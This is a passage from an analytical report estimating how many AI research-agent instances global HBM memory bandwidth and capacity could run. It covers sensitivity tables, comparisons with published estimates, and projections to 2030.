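The first ceiling is set by memory bandwidth. Epoch AI estimates that all AI chips shipped since 2022 have a combined 70 million TB/s, which can serve as an estimate of the world's stock at about the end of 2025. If companies give 10% of it to research agents and achieve half the listed bandwidth, because software is imperfect and demand varies over the day, the agents have 3.5 million TB/s. In the running example, 13 tasks of 100,000 tokens each share an accelerator's 8 TB/s, so each task needs 0.62 TB/s. The agents' bandwidth is therefore enough for about 5.7 million instances, each producing 28 tokens per second.

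The same chips hold roughly 2 EB of high-bandwidth memory. A tenth of that is 200 million GB, of which about 93% is usable if other chips resemble the B300. Each instance takes up 22 GB, including 16.4 GB of cache and a share of the model's weights, so the memory can hold at most about 8.4 million instances. Utilisation doesn't change this limit, because a cache takes up the same space whether or not the processor is reading it.

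At this speed, bandwidth is therefore a tighter limit than memory capacity. If operators let each instance slow to 19 tokens per second, the same bandwidth would serve 8.4 million instances. That many would fill the memory, so slowing them further would not make room for more. Both limits include chips that customers had not yet installed, and excluding those chips could lower the limits by 10–20%.

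### Which assumptions matter most

The table changes one assumption at a time. The two larger models run on racks of 72 B300s, because they don't fit on one accelerator.

| Changed assumption | Bandwidth ceiling | Capacity ceiling | Instances that can run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.7 million | 8.4 million | 5.7 million |
| Context of 10,000 tokens | 58 million | 83 million | 58 million |
| Context of 1 million tokens | 0.7 million | 1.1 million | 0.7 million |
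| Llama 3 405B | 4.7 million | 7.1 million | 4.7 million |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 34 million | 51 million | 34 million |
| 10 tokens per second | 16 million | 8.4 million | 8.4 million |
| 100 tokens per second | 1.6 million | 8.4 million | 1.6 million |
| 1% of the stock for research | 0.6 million | 0.8 million | 0.6 million |
| 30% of the stock for research | 17 million | 25 million | 17 million |
| 25% utilisation | 2.8 million | 8.4 million | 2.8 million |
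| 75% utilisation | 8.5 million | 8.4 million | 8.4 million |

The number of AI researchers the memory can run depends most on context length, changing about 80-fold between 10,000 and 1 million tokens. Varying the share allocated to research changes the number 30-fold, while plausible values for speed and utilisation change it only three- to fivefold.

The number of weights has little effect on how many instances the memory can run. Llama 3 405B has almost six times as many weights as the example model, but each time a rack reads them, more than 700 tasks share the reading. The racks would run a little over a third fewer instances of it than the 7.5 million they could run of the example model, and nearly all of that difference comes from its larger cache. DeepSeek-V3 has even more weights but allows far more instances, because its compressed cache needs only about 3.5 GB for 100,000 tokens.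 With DeepSeek-V3, arithmetic would be nearly as tight a limit as memory.

An average context of 100,000 tokens looks reasonable for agents. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf* tests hardware by replaying coding sessions that grow beyond that length. Sessions start short, so an average of 100,000 fits sessions that end at around 200,000. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) presents a benchmark for coding agents that allows contexts of 1 million tokens. If research agents commonly worked at that length, the base case would be about eight times too high, unless their models had compressed caches.

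The 10% share is harder to defend, because training and experiments need the same accelerators. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) estimates how a leading AI company would divide its computing power at the end of 2027. It supplements AI 2027, a scenario in which AI automates AI research within a few years. The forecast allots 35% to experiments, 22% to synthetic training data, 20% to training runs, 13% to outside customers and only 6% to running the research agents. Dean keeps that last share low because running more agents would leave too little computing power for their experiments.

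OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, a page of research summaries. If each company used 6% of its computing power for research agents, together they would use 1.2–1.8% of the world's total, enough to run 0.7 to 1 million instances in the base case. Google, Meta and Chinese companies would add to this. The 5.7 million figure is therefore better read as the number of instances the memory could support if AI companies prioritized research agents than as an estimate of how many were running.

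A company could raise the share quickly by serving fewer customers. Going from 6% to 12% would immediately double the number of agents, while HBM output will take well over a year to double. But the company would lose revenue, and the new agents might have little to do without accelerators for their experiments.

### Fewer fast instances or more slow ones

An operator can use the same memory to run many slow instances or a few fast ones. vLLM (2026), the open-source serving engine project, describes this choice in terms of cost, which determines how many agents fit in a hardware budget, and delay, which determines how quickly each agent finishes its reasoning and tool use.

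*Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the Liminal model, calculates both extremes for 128 chips with 4 TB/s of memory bandwidth each. With 128,000 tokens of context, the chips can run one copy of Llama 3 405B at 743 tokens per second or about 380 copies at 42 tokens per second each. Together, the slower copies produce about 21 times as much text. For DeepSeek-V3, the chips can run one copy at 657 tokens per second or about 2,700 copies at 41 each, with 170 times the combined output. The gain is larger because DeepSeek-V3's cache is so small that almost all the data a single copy reads from memory is weights, and the slower copies share those reads.

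Measurements on Rubin show the same pattern. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports results that the benchmark organisation MLCommons published in November. With 1,536 simultaneous requests, a Vera Rubin NVL72 system produced 48,929 tokens per second, or 32 for each request. With five requests, the same class of system gave each one 161 tokens per second but produced only 804 in total.

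Suppose a research task needs a million tokens, each depending on the ones before. A slow instance would finish in 8.7 hours and a fast one in 1.7. In 8.7 hours, the system with slow instances would complete 1,536 tasks, while the one with fast instances would complete about 25. Fast instances are worth using only if other work has to wait for the result, for example when one agent must choose an experiment before hundreds of others can run it.

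Sharing also delays the start of each answer. With 1,536 requests, one in ten waited more than 9 seconds for the first token, compared with 0.2 seconds when there were five. An agent that makes hundreds of short tool calls would face this delay on each call, so sharing might slow it more than the drop in token speed alone would.

Adding memory without adding bandwidth lets a full rack hold more instances, but each runs more slowly. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* lists Nvidia's GB200 rack with 13.4 TB of HBM and its GB300 rack with 20.7 TB, both with 576 TB/s of memory bandwidth. Filled with the example tasks, the GB200 rack would hold about 810 instances at 43 tokens per second each, and the GB300 rack about 1,260 at 28. Both would produce about 35,000 tokens per second in total. Comparing the racks by instance count alone can therefore mislead, because the GB300 rack would hold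 55% more instances but produce almost no more output.

### Published estimates

Published estimates range from a few hundred thousand to almost two billion, mostly because they count different things. Besides Dean's forecast, the main ones are two Epoch AI pieces, *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* (2025) and *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026). A personal blog post, 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), gives a figure based partly on money.

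| Estimate | Number | Hardware covered | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dean | 300,000 to 600,000 copies during 2027 | 6% of one leading company's | memory bandwidth and capacity |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | 7 million workers (400,000 to 300 million) | OpenAI's, for inference | arithmetic and token use |
| 01.me | 6.8 million workers in early 2026 | the whole world's | revenue, among other methods |
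| Li and Bye | tens to hundreds of millions of frontier agents, or 1.9 billion on DeepSeek V4 Pro | all made with HBM shipped from 2025 to 2027 | HBM shipments |

Two of these numbers are close to the 5.7 million in the base case, but they don't confirm it, since one covers a single company in 2025 and the other covers paid AI work worldwide.

Dean's calculation is the most similar to the one above. It assumes a future inference chip with 720 TB/s of bandwidth and 17.8 TB of HBM, running a model with the equivalent of 10 trillion dense weights. The weights take up 5 TB in 4-bit form, leaving about 11 TB for caches. That space fits 440 copies, each with a context of 20,000 tokens and running at 45 tokens per second. At the other extreme, ten chips share one model and run ten copies at 1,350 tokens per second. The forecast falls between the two, with 300,000 copies at 230 tokens per second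 in early 2027 and 600,000 at 430 by the end of the year. Its summary gives a rounder figure of about 1 million.

Fitting 440 copies depends on an efficient cache. The model has 250 layers with 50,000 numbers each, so storing a full key and value for each of 20,000 tokens would take 250 GB in 4-bit form, and only 44 copies would fit. Dean's figure holds if the model's attention design shrinks the cache tenfold, which grouped-query or latent attention can do.

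The forecast doesn't depend on the special chip, though. Dean assumes 4,000 of them in early 2027, with a total bandwidth of 2.9 million TB/s. About 2,100 racks of 72 Rubin GPUs would provide the same bandwidth, and about 3,400 racks would match their memory capacity.

Dean's count is much lower than 5.7 million mainly because the copies are faster. Each copy uses about 9.6 TB/s, roughly 16 times as much as an instance in the base case, but runs eight times as fast. It reads 42 GB per token, compared with 22 GB in the base case, which is fairly close for such different models. At the base case's 28 tokens per second and 22 GB per token, the bandwidth Dean forecasts for early 2027 would be enough for 4.7 million instances.

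Epoch AI's 2025 estimate starts from tokens instead. OpenAI had about 480,000 H100-equivalents for inference, enough arithmetic for 10 to 100 trillion GPT-5 tokens a day. The estimate from usage figures was about 20 trillion, and the combined estimate was 19 trillion. Epoch AI then divided by the tokens in a human workday. A person thinking at 380 words a minute uses about 240,000 tokens in eight hours, which would give 80 million workers. On software tasks, however, GPT-5 needed 100,000 to 1 million tokens for an hour of human work, which would give 2.4 to 24 million. The figure of 7 million workers is a compromise between the two methods.

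This estimate accounts for memory only indirectly, by assuming that the chips use 5–30% of their arithmetic capacity. Epoch AI acknowledges in a note that memory bandwidth usually limits inference with long contexts and that a better model would count it directly. If the 480,000 H100-equivalents each had an H100's bandwidth, they could run only about 1.3 million of the example's instances at 50% utilisation. Together, these would generate about 3 trillion tokens a day, a sixth of Epoch AI's figure. Chat messages need much less context than research, so Epoch AI's figure may be right for ChatGPT but too high for AI researchers.

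By October 2026, Epoch AI had switched to basing its estimate on memory. Li and Bye convert projected HBM shipments into a number of GB300 GPUs, then multiply by the number of agents each GPU can run. They count one continuously running session as an agent. For frontier models, the estimate is 33 to 171 million agents, according to Epoch AI's research summary. Running day and night, these agents would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees.

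The HBM output estimated earlier for those three years, 14.2 EB, would be enough for about 49 million GB300s. Spread over that many GPUs, Li and Bye's totals come to 0.7–3.5 agents per GPU for frontier models and 39 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The formulas above give 6.5 per GPU in the base case and 39 for DeepSeek-V3, at 50% utilisation. The exact match for DeepSeek is partly luck, since V4 Pro is a newer model. But the comparison suggests that the formulas are about right for open models and that the base case is two to ten times too high for the best closed ones. With frontier models, the estimate of 5.7 million would fall to roughly 0.6–3 million.

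Li (2026) introduced an index in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* that rates chips by their memory and chip-to-chip links as well as their arithmetic. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li combines the index with sales data and finds that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. An estimate that scales the number of AI workers with arithmetic would have missed almost half of that growth.

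Li and Bye also compare their count with demand. Using only a fifth of the computing power to serve paying customers would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year at current prices. If revenue followed its recent trend, it would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. If customers don't buy that much, AI companies could have spare accelerators for research, and the research share could rise well above 6%.

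### From instances to research output

The most serious objection to these counts is that they treat each running instance of a model as equivalent to a researcher. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models, including the two that led its capability index, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own work. None met its standard for an employee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. If a model can't judge which experiments are worth running, adding memory to run more copies of it won't fix that.

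The usual reply is that the number of instances could compensate for their limitations. Epoch AI estimates that frontier AI companies employ around 10,000 people in total, not all of them researchers. The base case has 570 instances per employee, so they could match the present workforce even if it took hundreds of instances to do one person's work. This argument is stronger for tasks that people can split up and check, such as testing many variants of a training method. It is weaker for choosing a research direction, where 570 mediocre suggestions may be worth less than one good one.

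Research also has steps that can't run in parallel. In a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, Phil Trammell argues that progress may stall even with millions of automated researchers, because someone has to divide their work, coordinate it and combine the results. If research output grew only with the square root of the number of instances, the 80-fold range in instances due to context length would become a ninefold range in output. Extra HBM would then increase output by less than it increased the number of instances, and faster instances would be worth more.

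One automated researcher may also need several instances. An Anthropic experiment with automated alignment researchers cost about $22 per researcher-hour, according to *Model size scaling in 2023 2031*, a page on the forum LessWrong. At $25 per million output tokens, $22 would buy up to 880,000 tokens, which is the hourly output of nearly nine base-case instances. Some of the money must have paid for input, so the actual output was lower. At nine instances each, the base case would support about 650,000 such researchers.

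Accounting for waiting time, by contrast, raises the estimate, because the base case assumes that every instance writes all the time. If agents wrote only a quarter of the time, the bandwidth could serve 23 million of them instead of 5.7 million, but the memory could hold the caches of only 8.4 million. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) describes how agents in general can exhaust a system's memory capacity while its bandwidth and arithmetic units are both underused.

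Operators can get past that ceiling by moving the caches of waiting agents to ordinary memory. With 23 million agents, about 17 million would be waiting at any moment. Their caches would take up 0.28 EB, which is more than all the HBM in the research share but less than 1% of the DRAM the world makes in a year. Ordinary memory is scarce too, but there seems to be enough for this. The bigger question is how often agents wait, and for how long. EPCC's *TEAS Bench* (2026), a benchmark from Edinburgh and Imperial College London, separates the time a model spends computing from the time it waits for tools. Measuring research agents this way would replace the assumption that they compute a quarter of the time.

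Quilici and colleagues report that over 95% of the tokens in their agent benchmark can come from stored caches, so deleting the caches instead would multiply the prefill work up to 20-fold. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference* therefore treats the source of a system's reused caches (HBM, the host's memory or recomputation) as one of the main things to measure.

Better models might also need fewer tokens for the same result. If a new model solved problems in half the tokens, the same number of instances would do twice as much research on the same HBM. Epoch AI finds that the price of a given level of performance on five benchmarks has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, probably because of smaller models and better software as well as shorter answers.

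So far, though, users seem to have used much of the gain for longer reasoning. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built a price index from about 21,000 posted prices. Adjusted for quality, the price of AI services fell by about half each year, but the price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models used more tokens. The estimated rate of decline depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks, and the price a buyer pays is only a rough guide to memory use. Still, a forecast shouldn't assume that tokens per result will fall just because models improve, since a lab with a better model will probably give it harder research problems.

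### The count in 2030

The next table takes installed HBM for later years from the supply scenarios and applies the base-case assumptions, including the 10% share, contexts of 100,000 tokens and 50% utilisation.

| | End of 2026 | 2030, low | 2030, middle | 2030, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth ceiling at 28 tokens per second | 22 million | 146 million | 252 million | 447 million |
| Capacity ceiling | 31 million | 142 million | 193 million | 260 million |
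| Tokens per second for each instance when memory is full | 19 | 28 | 36 | 48 |

The number of instances rises from 22 million at the end of 2026 to between 142 and 260 million in 2030. Newer generations of HBM add bandwidth faster than capacity, so capacity replaces bandwidth as the tighter limit in all three scenarios, though only just in the low one. Nvidia's move to shorter stacks would make capacity even more limiting relative to bandwidth. Operators could then use the spare bandwidth to run each instance faster, and better ways of moving idle caches would become more valuable.

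The high scenario supports less than twice as many instances as the low one, though its instances are also faster. Context length has a much larger effect. If the average context grew to 1 million tokens by 2030 and caches didn't shrink, even the high scenario would support only about 34 million instances, a quarter of what the low scenario supports at today's assumed length. A compressed cache like DeepSeek-V3's would raise the count about sixfold. Developers' choices about attention therefore affect the number of AI researchers in 2030 more than the difference in memory supply between the two scenarios does.

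These figures can't establish that HBM will be the main limit on how many AI researchers can run. If AI spending slumped or electricity ran short, the formulas would still count idle accelerators as running agents. The count also can't show how fast AI research would go, since that depends on the models' quality and how many experiments they can run. In Dean's forecast, the number of copies only doubles during 2027, while the speed-up of AI research rises from 4-fold to 2,000-fold. Nearly all of that increase comes from assumptions about how capable the models become, which can't be tested by estimating memory supply.
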